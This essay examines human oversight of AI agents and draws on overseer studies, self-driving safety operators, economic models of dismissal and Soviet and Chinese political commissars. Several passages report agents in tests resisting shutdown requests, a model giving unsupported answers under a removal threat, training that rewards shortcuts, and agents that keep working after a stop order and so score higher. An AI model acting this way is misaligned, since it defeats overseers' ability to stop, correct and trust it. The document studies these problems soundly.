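Noticing a problem doesn't always lead to action either. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, where 12 people supervised three web tasks at once, the agent guessed the aquarium's youth ticket price in six runs because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

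### Why attention fails

The oldest explanation is that people stop looking for failures that rarely happen. This is partly reasonable, since if an agent's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, the same number of checks finds a tenth as many errors. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users, who similarly said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the system had been doing well. But people adjust to the failures they have seen, which may not include rare, severe ones.

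The experiment suggests that the warning from a visible failure wears off quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The size of this drop is very uncertain, because the second group had only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across all tasks, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

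When approval requests are frequent, overseers can also start approving them without reading. An overseer who has approved a hundred harmless commands has learned that approval is the usual response. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* attributes this "approval fatigue" to asking one person to pursue a goal, judge each of the agent's steps and foresee the consequences at the same time.

Overseers who stop watching also lose track of what the agent is doing. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less they know about the situation when they have to take over the cases it can't manage. Developers using agents report something similar. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size took him quite a while, because he hadn't written the code and had to understand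 it first. Each correction makes this worse, because the agent may also have changed other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again.

An overseer who has looked away may not have time to catch up before the agent acts again. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person who returns after 45 minutes has a long record to read before they can judge whether to stop the agent. Someone who watches throughout may also fall behind. Eight of Tang and colleagues' participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing some of them, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

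Summaries could save overseers time, but they can also hide errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising an agent's finished work with 12 participants, who recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text containing linked evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the three designs, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a sensible plan could plausibly distract people from a step that the agent carried out badly.

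### Better interfaces and selective review

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi draw a strong conclusion from such findings in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents for long periods lose the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. They add that this could make the agents worse too. If a developer trains a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the system learns to produce confident summaries instead of work that holds up when checked.

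The paper's evidence for a lasting decline comes largely from other settings, including chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. Nobody has yet followed a group of agent overseers for a year and tested them at the start and end. Experiments with agents provide better support for the short-term lapses. The feedback loop is a reasonable concern about training, but the paper presents it as a possibility rather than an observation.

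One reply is that overseers miss errors because displays are long and badly organised, so a better display should help them catch more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom study them closely, and that no display can stop a reviewer from being tired or give a novice the knowledge to judge the work.

So far the evidence favours their answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their clearer display on the most successful of the three summaries, but it raised accuracy only from 72.9% to 77.1%. People also became more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted, perhaps partly because the display put green ticks beside requirements the agent reported as complete, even when they weren't. A display that used an independent check might do better, but this study didn't test one.

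The other reply is to ask people to make fewer decisions. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether a person can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells an agent whose appeal depends on working with few interruptions. But Simon Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI on his weblog, also accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

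Claude Code now offers an intermediate setting, in which a classifier checks each action for destructive effects, such as deleting many files, before it runs (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Willison considers this better than asking the user to approve every action, but notes that it would not have stopped the action in 11% of the cases Anthropic reported. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

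Selective review, in which a filter chooses which actions a person reads, catches more harmful actions than full review when f × h is greater than a. Here f is the share of harmful actions the filter passes on, h is the share of those the person catches with fewer actions to read, and a is the share the person catches when reviewing every action. If the filter passes on 90% of harmful actions, a tired reviewer who caught 40% under full review needs to catch only 45% of those passed on to do better. A careful reviewer who caught 85% would need to catch 95%. Selective review is therefore most promising where reviewers miss the most under full review, and it saves human hours in both cases.

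It does not keep the overseer in practice, however, and it may leave them with only the hardest cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend regular work without AI to maintain skill, along with breaks and rotation. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. Unlike usage data, planted errors directly show how often overseers fail to step in when they should. They also keep errors common enough that overseers continue to expect them.

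The programming experiment offers some support for that idea. Between the two rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but more of their checks addressed the task's risks, and they understood the results of those checks better. Practice may account for some of the gain, and one participant said that seeing how her solutions had performed made her suspect a trap. But an overseer who expects traps is more alert, which is the purpose of planting errors. The main danger is that managers use results on planted errors to rank employees, who then learn to spot those errors instead of real ones.

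### Safety operators in self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars employ safety operators, who sit in the car and take control when it makes a mistake. They are the closest existing counterpart to the co-located overseer of an AI agent, but their job is easier in some ways. Supervision is their only task, their employer trains them for it, and they can see the road themselves instead of relying on the car's reports.

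On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her and never classified her as a pedestrian. The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

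Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

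Federal investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car, but they also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one, whereas airlines keep two pilots in the cockpit as a safeguard. A camera recorded the operator, but managers seldom reviewed the footage. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

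The case shows how reducing false alarms can lead to a missed stop. Uber made its software less ready to brake and relied on a person to brake when the software didn't. That person had very little time to react and, after many uneventful miles, little reason to expect to have to. A car in traffic can't wait for approval, but a software agent can, so an approval gate would spare its overseer this problem.

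California requires companies testing self-driving cars there to report disengagements, when the technology fails or the human operator has to take over for safety. A low rate can come from easy roads, instructions to intervene only in emergencies, or an operator who isn't watching, as well as from good software, which people often assume is the reason. The count also includes takeovers that turned out to be unnecessary and omits cases where the operator should have taken over but didn't.

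Simulation can fill part of this gap. In 2020, researchers at Waymo, the self-driving car company, published an analysis of 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with an operator at the wheel. After each takeover, they simulated what the car would have done without it. They counted 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted 29 more if the operators hadn't taken over. If the simulations were right, operators prevented more contacts than occurred. But Waymo built and ran the simulations, which relied on assumptions about how other drivers would have behaved.

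The operator's job gets harder as the car becomes more reliable. Suppose an operator covers 100 miles in a shift. If the car needs help every 1,000 miles, the operator must act about once in ten shifts. If it needs help only every 50,000 miles, the operator must act once in 500 shifts, or roughly once in two years of full-time work, and still be ready to act within seconds.

Some robotaxi services have since changed what the human in the car can do. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals to drive it with. Stopping may be enough when a car is about to hit something, but a car stopped in a lane can be a hazard itself. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin with no monitor on board. Waymo had already been carrying passengers with no one in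 the driver's seat for several years.

The official US crash data aren't enough to determine how much these monitors contribute. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and its records show whether an operator was in the vehicle. But the records don't include crashes that a monitor prevented or the miles driven with and without one, and companies can withhold the description of what happened as confidential. Comparing crash rates before and after a company removed its monitors would also be misleading, because a company is likely to remove them first where its cars already drive best.

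## Does an agent perform differently because it can be removed?

An overseer's power to remove an agent affects results when the overseer uses it. It could also affect runs in which nobody intervenes, if the agent behaves differently because someone might remove it. The software in a self-driving car would normally drive the same way whether or not a safety monitor could stop it, but a learner driver would probably drive differently if the examiner in the passenger seat could stop them. Economists have studied this effect in people for decades and found reasons to expect both better and worse work.

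### Dismissal and control among people

In 1984, Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published the standard account of how the threat of dismissal disciplines employees. In their model, employees dislike effort, and employers catch only some of those who shirk. Put simply, an employee works if q × L is at least k, where q is the chance that a shirker loses the job, L is how much worse off that would leave him, and k is how much he dislikes the effort. If k is 10 and a shirker has a 20% chance of dismissal, L must be at least 50. Closer monitoring raises q, so it makes people work harder. The threat fails if the employee could easily find an equally good job, because L is then close to zero.

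Close control can also reduce initiative. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why with a different model. A manager and an employee can carry out one of several projects or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are bad enough that neither would choose blindly. If they investigate, the manager has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the employee has probability e. A higher probability takes more effort.

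The manager's favourite project is worth B to her, and the employee's favourite is worth b to him. Their favourites may differ, so his is worth only αB to her on average, and hers only βb to him. Both α and β are greater than 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean that the two people's interests agree more closely. If the manager has the final say, she picks her own favourite when she is informed. Otherwise she accepts the employee's recommendation, much as Grigorev accepted the destroy command. The expected values are

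manager: EB + (1 − E)eαB − her cost of investigating

employee: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − his cost of investigating

The employee's work affects the choice only when the manager has learned nothing. He therefore investigates until the burden of a little more effort would exceed (1 − E)b times the extra chance of success, and he investigates less when the manager is informed more often.

Suppose B and b are both 1 and the employee's cost is e²/2, so he chooses e = 1 − E. The manager then gets E + α(1 − E)² before her own costs.

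| Chance that the manager is informed | Chance that the employee is informed | Manager's value if α = 0.9 | Manager's value if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Closer control makes the manager slightly worse off when the two people want nearly the same thing, even if it costs her nothing, but better off when their interests differ a lot.

The two models differ on monitoring because they describe different kinds of work. When the danger is shirking or theft, both sides know in advance what counts as bad behaviour, and monitoring makes it less attractive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows the right choice until someone has looked for it, and the manager's search makes the employee's search less useful.

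Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement that resembles removal power. The employee can start a project without approval, and the manager can stop it later at some loss to herself. She stops it only when switching to the project she prefers would gain her more than she loses by stopping his. The employee keeps more initiative than if he needed approval beforehand, but less than if she could never overrule him.

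The manager's authority can also affect what the employee tells her. Sharing information that would make her investigation easier helps him only if β is greater than e, because a better-informed manager will more often choose her favourite project over his. An employee who expects to find a good project himself, and who would get little from hers, is better off keeping quiet. If AI agents behaved this way, an overseer with more power might receive less information.

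Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld measured people's reactions to control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Participants playing employees received 120 points and chose how many to give to a participant playing the employer, who received two points for each one given. The employer could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. When the minimum was 10, employees gave about 23 points on average if left free and 17.5 if the employer imposed it. When it was 5, the averages were about 25 and 12. A minimum of 20 made little difference to the average because it forced the least generous employees to give more.

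Employees gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum than when the employer did, so they seem to have been reacting to the employer's distrust and not just to the limit. But Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times and reported in 2012 that the losses were mostly smaller. The original figures may overstate how strongly people usually react.

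### Which premises carry over to an AI agent

The threat of dismissal can make an employee work harder, because he would lose his wage and perhaps damage his career. An AI agent has no wage or career to lose, and it is unclear whether it holds back any effort that a threat could bring out. It also has no obvious reason to take offence at an overseer's distrust. The off-switch game doesn't depend on a threat, because its agent waits for the human's decision only in order to serve the human better.

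In 2019 and 2020, economists and AI researchers debated how much they could learn about AI from principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates work to an agent. The economist Robin Hanson criticised a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems gradually gain influence over the future. Hanson took the scenario to imply enormous agency rents, which are the gains an agent keeps because its interests differ from the principal's and the principal can't monitor it perfectly. He argued that the economic literature gave no reason to expect rents that large. Christiano replied that the rents could be ordinary in size, and that the greater danger was what AI systems might later do with them.

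That disagreement was about the distant future, but assumptions identified in the debate also determine whether a threat of removal could work today. In most of the economic models, the agent earns a wage. Something else the agent values, such as computing time, could replace the wage mathematically, but only if training has given the agent a goal that computing time serves. The models also usually assume that someone can enforce the contract, and they rarely consider an agent more capable than its principal. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work, or who can't recognise bad work, can't make much of a threat. Small changes in the models' assumptions can completely change their conclusions, so a result about employees may not apply to software even when the situations look alike.

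Some economists apply the theory to AI agents anyway. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models agents that receive a fixed payment plus a share of their team's measured output. They find effort costly and dislike risk, and they accept the work only if it pays at least as well as their alternative. Ray justifies the dislike of risk by noting that very low payoffs could use up an agent's budget and make it "power down". The best bonus for each unit of measured output is

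bonus = q/(1 + r·c·V)

Here q is the value of a unit of output, r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk, c is its cost of effort, and V is the amount of random error in the measurement. The agent's effort is the bonus divided by c. If r·c·V is 1, the bonus is half of q. If a supervising agent then halves V, the bonus rises to two thirds of q and effort rises by a third.

The supervisor improves performance without stopping anyone, because better measurement lets the designer tie rewards more closely to the work. This is a good example of the effect, but the model depends on human-like features that an AI agent may lack. It also leaves out dismissal, and Ray does not test it on real agents. Ray describes its agents as closer to those in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, than to a language model by itself. Its conclusions are therefore more plausible for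 training than for a finished model in use.

One benefit of dismissing human workers does apply easily to AI agents. A company that replaces its worst agents with better ones will improve its average results even if no agent responds to the threat of removal. But this gain comes from the replacements themselves, so an improvement after they begin is not evidence that the remaining agents are trying harder.

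### Promises and threats in a prompt

A simple way to look for an effect is to promise a model a reward or threaten it with a loss, and see whether its answers change. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested promised pay on 23 language models, using eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model did each task 20 times with each version of the prompt. The models got 68.6% of answers right when promised $0.50 for each correct answer, which was never actually paid, and 68.1% when told they would not be paid.

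For most combinations of model and task, the difference was at most two answers out of 20, and a model that did better on one task often did worse on another. The average therefore doesn't seem to hide some models improving while others got worse. Telling the models that they were human participants also made no difference.

Many language models can reason at greater or lesser length before they answer, so Belotti and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models have no effort to adjust. They argue that a model's architecture fixes the computation for each query, whatever the prompt offers. Their experiment also left little room for longer reasoning, because it limited each response, including the reasoning, to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and counted any longer response as wrong. A model that reasoned for longer because it was promised money could therefore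 have lost marks.

Other results suggest that a prompt can change how much a model writes without improving its work. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes tests of a small Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Its answers averaged 452 tokens without added motivation, 440 with a promise of money and 470 with a threat of losing money. The promise lowered its performance score by about 2%, and the threat had no statistically clear effect on the score. Yet the model's average rating of its own motivation before the task rose from 81 to 85 with the promise and to 89 with the threat. An agent's report of high motivation is therefore poor evidence that it will do better.

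The emotional tone of a prompt also seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), adding human-written angry sentences lowered accuracy by 0.1%, sentences expressing insecurity left it unchanged, and encouraging ones raised it by 2.2%.

A more relevant experiment threatened models with removal itself. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three models to label short texts about people who had the same names as 995 public figures. The models had to use only what the text stated or clearly implied. One text said that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. The correct label for her occupation was "cannot determine", although a model may know that a famous singer has that name.

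With standard instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of such cases, but never did so for invented names in the same texts. The researchers then added a warning that experts would check the labels and that annotators with low accuracy "are removed from the project". Luna's rate rose to 25.7%, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at or below 0.1%. However, the warning reduced how often Claude refrained from guessing a person's gender, from 86.3% of cases to 81.0%.

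Although the warning called for accuracy, it led the model to give more answers that broke the instructions. The model probably took accuracy to mean being right about the famous person. Of the 617 unsupported labels it gave public figures after the warning, 603 were true of the person with that name. Someone who checked those labels against an encyclopedia would have found nearly all of them correct, so a careless test could have shown an improvement even though the model had become worse at the assigned task.

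*Spurious Prompts* (2026) found that text unrelated to a task can steer a model's answers if researchers search for text that has this effect. An added sentence might therefore change the results even if it contains no threat. In Wang and Song's experiment, the threat raised the rate of unsupported occupations by 8.7 points, while an instruction to work as fast as possible raised it by 3.0, so the threat probably did more than any extra sentence would. But the threat mentioned both a check and removal, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Testing a warning about the check alone would help separate their effects.

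For an agent at work, asking for help is the closest equivalent of answering "cannot determine". If the threat of removal makes an agent less willing to admit that it lacks information, it may ask its overseer fewer questions and guess more often. This extrapolates from short labelling tasks in which the models faced no actual overseer, and two of the three models showed almost no effect on occupations.

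### Removal as a signal in training

A threat in a prompt does not change a model's parameters, so it can affect behaviour only through the text the model is processing. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the parameters so that behaviour that earns more reward becomes more common. If a halt ends a task without reward, training favours behaviour that leads to fewer halts. This can happen even if the model never reads about removal and has nothing like fear.

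Suppose a shortcut completes a task 90% of the time, a careful method completes it 70% of the time, and the agent is rewarded only for completing the task. Without an overseer, training favours the shortcut. If an overseer halts 30% of the shortcut runs, regardless of how they would have ended, the shortcut earns a reward only 63% of the time, and training favours the careful method. But if the overseer also wrongly halts 15% of the careful runs, the careful method succeeds only 59.5% of the time, and training favours the shortcut again. Wrongful stops therefore waste good runs and can also train the agent to take the shortcut.

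Developers may prefer that an agent learn nothing from halts. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that, under certain conditions, agents using some learning methods eventually behave as if they had never been interrupted. Such an agent has one less reason to avoid interruption, but it also misses any improvement that halts might have encouraged. This is a sensible choice when the overseer is there mainly to prevent harm, because developers can use other rewards to teach the agent to work better.

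Some models in tests have acted to avoid shutdown or replacement, though not necessarily out of anything like an employee's fear of dismissal. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts a shutdown request into an agent's task and lets the agent verify that the request is genuine. Agents that did not comply said, among other reasons, that the task took priority or that they doubted the request's authority.

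Such behaviour can distort measures of performance. An agent that keeps working after an order to stop may finish more tasks than one that obeys, so a test that counts only finished tasks would score it higher. If an agent acts differently when its results could get it replaced, its scores in those tests may also poorly predict how it works when it sees no sign that anyone will replace it.

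## Did dual command make armies fight better or worse?

People worked beside overseers who could end their careers long before AI agents did. Several communist governments placed a second officer, the political commissar, beside a unit's military commander to make sure he stayed loyal. The commander and commissar share authority over the unit under dual command, whereas single command, or unity of command, makes one person responsible for both the orders and the result.

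The commissar oversaw the commander from within the same unit, received the same reports and saw important orders before they went out. Often he could block an order or report the commander, but only a higher authority could dismiss the commander.

Between 1918 and 1942, the Soviet Union gave commissars a share of command three times and took it away three times. It is hard to tell from these reversals whether an army fights better with commissars, because the government always made other changes at the same time and usually changed the command system because of how the army was already performing.

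### The first commissars

The Bolsheviks needed trained officers for the civil war that followed their revolution, and most of the available ones had served the tsar. At the end of 1918, former tsarist officers made up more than three quarters of the Red Army's officer corps. They knew how to run a campaign, but they might defect to the enemy.

Leon Trotsky, who led the army, set out the commissar's powers in an order of April 1918, *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*. The commissar countersigned orders, and those of the higher Military Councils were valid only if at least one commissar had signed. His signature vouched for an order's motive, not its wisdom. If he disliked a purely military instruction, he had to let it stand and report his objection to the Military Council above. He could countermand an operational order only if he had grounds to believe its motive was counter-revolutionary.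 The commander alone was responsible for whether the operation succeeded.

This was an approval gate with narrow grounds for refusal, which suited an overseer who knew much less about the work than the commander he watched. But a treacherous order can look like a merely bad one. A commissar who saw a regiment sent into a hopeless position had to guess whether the commander was disloyal or mistaken, and he had strong reasons to be suspicious.

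Trotsky's order did not let the commissar dismiss the commander. But early commissars could arrest commanders for acts they considered counter-revolutionary, according to *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981), a US Army student paper. Later in 1918, Trotsky wrote that if a commissar and a commander kept disagreeing about essential matters, one of them would have to go, and it might be the commissar.

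Many commissars exceeded their powers and interfered in operations, which left soldiers unsure whom to obey. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine reports that commissars usually lacked military competence and that professional officers resented their interference.

Mikhail Frunze, who replaced Trotsky, began to restore single command in the mid-1920s. By 1925, more than 75% of corps commanders were party members, as were almost half of those leading companies, regiments and divisions, so the original reason for commissars had weakened. Frunze also complained that some commanders had gradually handed their functions to their commissars and could no longer make quick decisions of their own, much as Aghion and Tirole's model of initiative would predict. The army made the change unit by unit, depending on whether the party trusted the commander, and completed it by 1931. Political assistants remained,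 but they countersigned only orders on party matters.

### Restored, abolished, restored, abolished

The government brought commissars back in May 1937. According to Bruz (2025), in *A Comparative Historical Analysis of the Views of Anglo-American and Soviet Historians*, a statute issued that August gave the commissar and the commander shared responsibility for the unit's combat readiness, weapons and supplies. The two jointly signed all the unit's orders, assessed its officers, made or proposed appointments, and removed people from their posts. This power of removal covered the commander's subordinates but not the commander himself.

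Kliment Voroshilov, the defence minister, said commissars were brought back in 1937 because the army had more equipment and its soldiers had growing cultural and political needs. The Western historians Bruz reviews instead attribute the decision to Stalin's distrust of his officers and connect it with the purge of the army that began at about the same time. Soviet historians mostly repeated the official reason, and their view of the commissars' part in the purge changed with the party line. Books from the 1940s and early 1950s praised commissars for exposing traitors, while those from the years after Stalin's death emphasised that commissars had been victims too. The first Soviet work to argue that the government had been wrong to bring them back appeared in 1990.

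The commissars were certainly victims of the purge. Bruz cites two Western historians' figures, which show that the purge claimed all 17 army commissars, 25 of the 28 corps commissars and at least 20,000 political workers. The historian Timothy Colton concluded that some commissars helped the purge and some obstructed it, but most just tried to survive. A commissar trying to survive had good reason to avoid decisions that might later look disloyal. In the spring of 1938, the army's newspaper complained that many commissars were still passively watching the military specialists work. They were not using all their formal authority.

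In August 1940, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet abolished commissars again and gave each commander a political deputy who served under him. Its decree, *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), justifies the change on the grounds that commissars had completed their basic tasks and commanders had grown much stronger. It does not mention the recent war against Finland, in which a far smaller army had inflicted enormous losses on Soviet forces. *An Outline of Soviet Military Law* reports that people blamed the chaos of that campaign directly on double command. *June 22 1941*, a discussion of the historian Aleksandr Nekrich's work on the German invasion, lists the abolition among measures taken that year to strengthen command and notes that the purges had weakened the officer corps.

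Germany invaded in June 1941, and the Soviet Union brought back commissars on 16 July. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) said that war had widened political work and made commanders' jobs harder, so political workers had to take on military responsibility as well. The commissar now shared full and equal responsibility with the commander for the unit's military tasks. He had to strengthen the commander's authority and also keep strict control over whether the unit carried out the high command's orders, and these duties could conflict. Connolly gives a less flattering reason for the reversal, that Soviet forces were being overwhelmed and people in Ukraine were welcoming the Germans as liberators.

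The last reversal came on 9 October 1942. In the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), the government acknowledged that the system had grown out of distrust of commanders. It said commanders had since proved their loyalty and skill in battle, and that keeping commissars could become "a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops". Commanders took full responsibility for military and political life. The most capable commissars were to move into command posts, and the rest became deputies again.

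The decree is unusually direct evidence that the people who ran the system thought it had a drawback. But a government that had just decided to abolish commissars would naturally have emphasised their faults, and the decree also credits them with a decisive part in strengthening the army during the civil war.

Deputies kept some influence even though commanders could give them orders. Connolly writes that by 1981 the deputies ran political education, looked after morale and helped evaluate officers. A commander therefore had reason to stay on good terms with his deputy.

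### Commander and commissar in China today

China still has dual command. In *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, Lim (2026) explains how it works in the People's Liberation Army, which serves the Communist Party rather than the state. Commander and commissar hold equal rank. In a regiment or larger formation, a party standing committee of about five or six leading members makes the major decisions, including military ones. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. Once the committee has decided, the commander carries out the military part and the commissar the political part.

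In an emergency, the commander may decide alone and report to the party committee afterwards. The commissar does not formally evaluate the commander, but does give the commander's superior an opinion of his performance. So, as in most of the Soviet periods, the commissar can contribute to a commander's removal but cannot order it.

The commissar may also have to replace the commander. In March 1988, during a clash with Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over the ship's operations from the captain. Chinese naval commissars now have to study naval operations and pass exams in them. Some officers move between the two careers. A 2021 analysis that Lim cites found that five past commissars of the air force had previously held senior commands, and three went on to command the air force.

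A commissar who has attended every meeting already knows what the unit is doing and why, which gives him an advantage over a successor from outside if the commander has to be replaced. Critics of dual command tend to overlook this. But the commissar is useful as a replacement only if he can do the commander's job, and early Soviet commissars usually could not.

Some scholars doubt that commanders and political officers are really equal. They argue that military officers outnumber political ones on the committees and that the drive to modernise has favoured the commanders. Lim considers the evidence uncertain.

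### The argument over two commanders

Critics make two main complaints, and Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, sets out both fairly before answering them.

Dual command can make decisions slower and worse. Two commanders take longer to agree than one takes to decide, and if they are equals, nobody present can settle a disagreement. Subordinates may receive conflicting orders or take sides. Shared responsibility can also weaken each commander's judgement, because to keep the peace, either may go along with a plan he doubts. The US Army makes unity of command a principle of war largely for these reasons.

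The other concerns the commander's behaviour. If the officer beside him can damage his career, he may protect himself at the expense of the unit, and his subordinates may stop trying anything new.

Lim replies that most military decisions are not urgent. Western commanders already consult their staff when they have time, and disagreement can expose a mistake that one person would have missed. Written orders can prevent some of the confusion. When there is no time, the emergency rule lets the commander act alone. Lim admits that the meaning of "emergency" is vague. A bigger problem may be that a Chinese commander who acts alone must explain himself to a committee whose secretary is usually the commissar, so he may wait when he ought to act.

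Lim answers the complaint about political supervision by arguing that Western commanders already accept limits from military lawyers and foreign policy advisers. He adds that a political officer might have helped the United States in Vietnam and the Middle East, where it won battles without achieving its political goals. This is a fair point about the value of political advice, but lawyers and advisers do not share command. A commander who ignores them still has sole authority over the order.

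Lim proposes a political officer different from China's, one who would serve mainly at brigade or regiment level and above, might rank one grade below the commander, and would concentrate on whether operations serve political goals. This would remove most of the delay and deadlock by giving up the equality between commander and political officer that defines dual command. The proposal is closer to the system the Soviet Union adopted in 1942 than to the dual command it abandoned. The essay explains how a better system might work, but it offers no measurements of how well any existing one does.

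### What the quantitative studies measure

Military historians have many anecdotes about good and bad commissars, but the comparative studies mostly address coup-proofing, the broader practice of arranging an army so that it cannot seize power. A ruler might promote officers for loyalty, forbid units to train together, insist on approving every movement, or create a second force to watch the first. Commissars can be part of this.

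In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compared the armies of North and South Vietnam, and those of Iraq and Iran during their war in the 1980s. She examined how each army promoted officers, trained, organised command and handled information, then judged whether its units could carry out basic tactics and more complex operations. Her assessments are graded historical judgements, so they don't give a single number for the effect.

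North Vietnam's army generally did well on both counts and South Vietnam's did poorly, although a South Vietnamese division with better practices also fought better. Iraq is the most useful comparison because its practices changed during its war with Iran. After serious defeats in 1986, Saddam Hussein loosened his controls over part of the army, and by 1988 those forces were carrying out large, complicated offensives. The country and the enemy were the same, which rules out many other explanations. But Iraq was also using chemical weapons on a large scale, and Iran was exhausted.

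North Vietnam's army, the most effective of the four, had political officers throughout the war, so having them is not enough to ruin an army. Promotion, training and freedom to make decisions in the field seem to matter more. If so, a commissar would do the most damage by interfering with those, for example by getting capable officers dismissed.

Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt looked for a statistical pattern in a 2011 study of wars between states from 1967 to 1999. They measured coup-proofing by how far a country divided its ground forces among rival organisations, such as an army and a presidential guard. If each organisation has a share s of the troops, the effective number of organisations is

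N = 1/Σs²

A country with a single army scores 1. If a guard holds 20% of the troops, the score is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5, and two equal forces score 2. Pilster and Böhmelt measured battlefield performance by the ratio of the two sides' losses and used regression to allow for other differences between them. Countries that divided their forces more than their opponents did tended to do worse in battle.

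That supports the general view that protecting against coups makes armies fight worse. But the study measured how far a country's military was divided into rival forces, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of commissars. A country with one army and a commissar in every company would still score 1. Rival forces may fail to cooperate because they have separate headquarters, radios and supplies, whereas a commissar and a commander share all of these.

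A study of the Red Army itself offers closer evidence on the effect of fear. Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov used more than 100 million Soviet personnel records from the Second World War to compare soldiers from places that had suffered more and less repression under Stalin before the war. Soldiers from the more repressed places were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they received fewer decorations for personal bravery. They conclude that repression made soldiers more obedient but reduced their initiative. The study did not compare units with and without commissars, but it suggests that both sides of the argument could be right about different parts of performance.

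Party leaders may have made such a trade deliberately. *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966), a paper from the research organisation RAND, concludes that they knew about the resulting problems with morale and efficiency and accepted them in exchange for detailed control. If so, results in battle measure only part of what they wanted. They would have accepted many slow decisions from a commissar who prevented a mutiny, a benefit that casualty ratios don't measure.

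### Why the Soviet record can't settle the question

The Red Army won and lost under both systems:

| Campaign | Command system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, December 1939 | Dual | Heavy losses and little progress |
| Finland, February to March 1940 | Dual | Soviet forces broke through the main Finnish defences |
| German invasion, June to mid-July 1941 | Single | Collapse of much of the front and the loss of Minsk |
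| Kiev, September 1941 | Dual | The Germans encircled and destroyed several armies |
| Moscow, December 1941 | Dual | A successful counter-offensive |
| Stalingrad, November 1942 | Single | Soviet forces encircled a German army |

The contrast between defeat at Kiev and victory at Stalingrad is weak evidence that commissars were disastrous, because the Stalingrad offensive began less than six weeks after their abolition and planning for it had started earlier. By the time of the offensive, the army also had more weapons and more experienced officers. The early failures in the Finnish war are also hard to blame on double command, since the army broke through two months later with its commissars still in place. It had first brought in more troops and artillery and prepared the attack properly.

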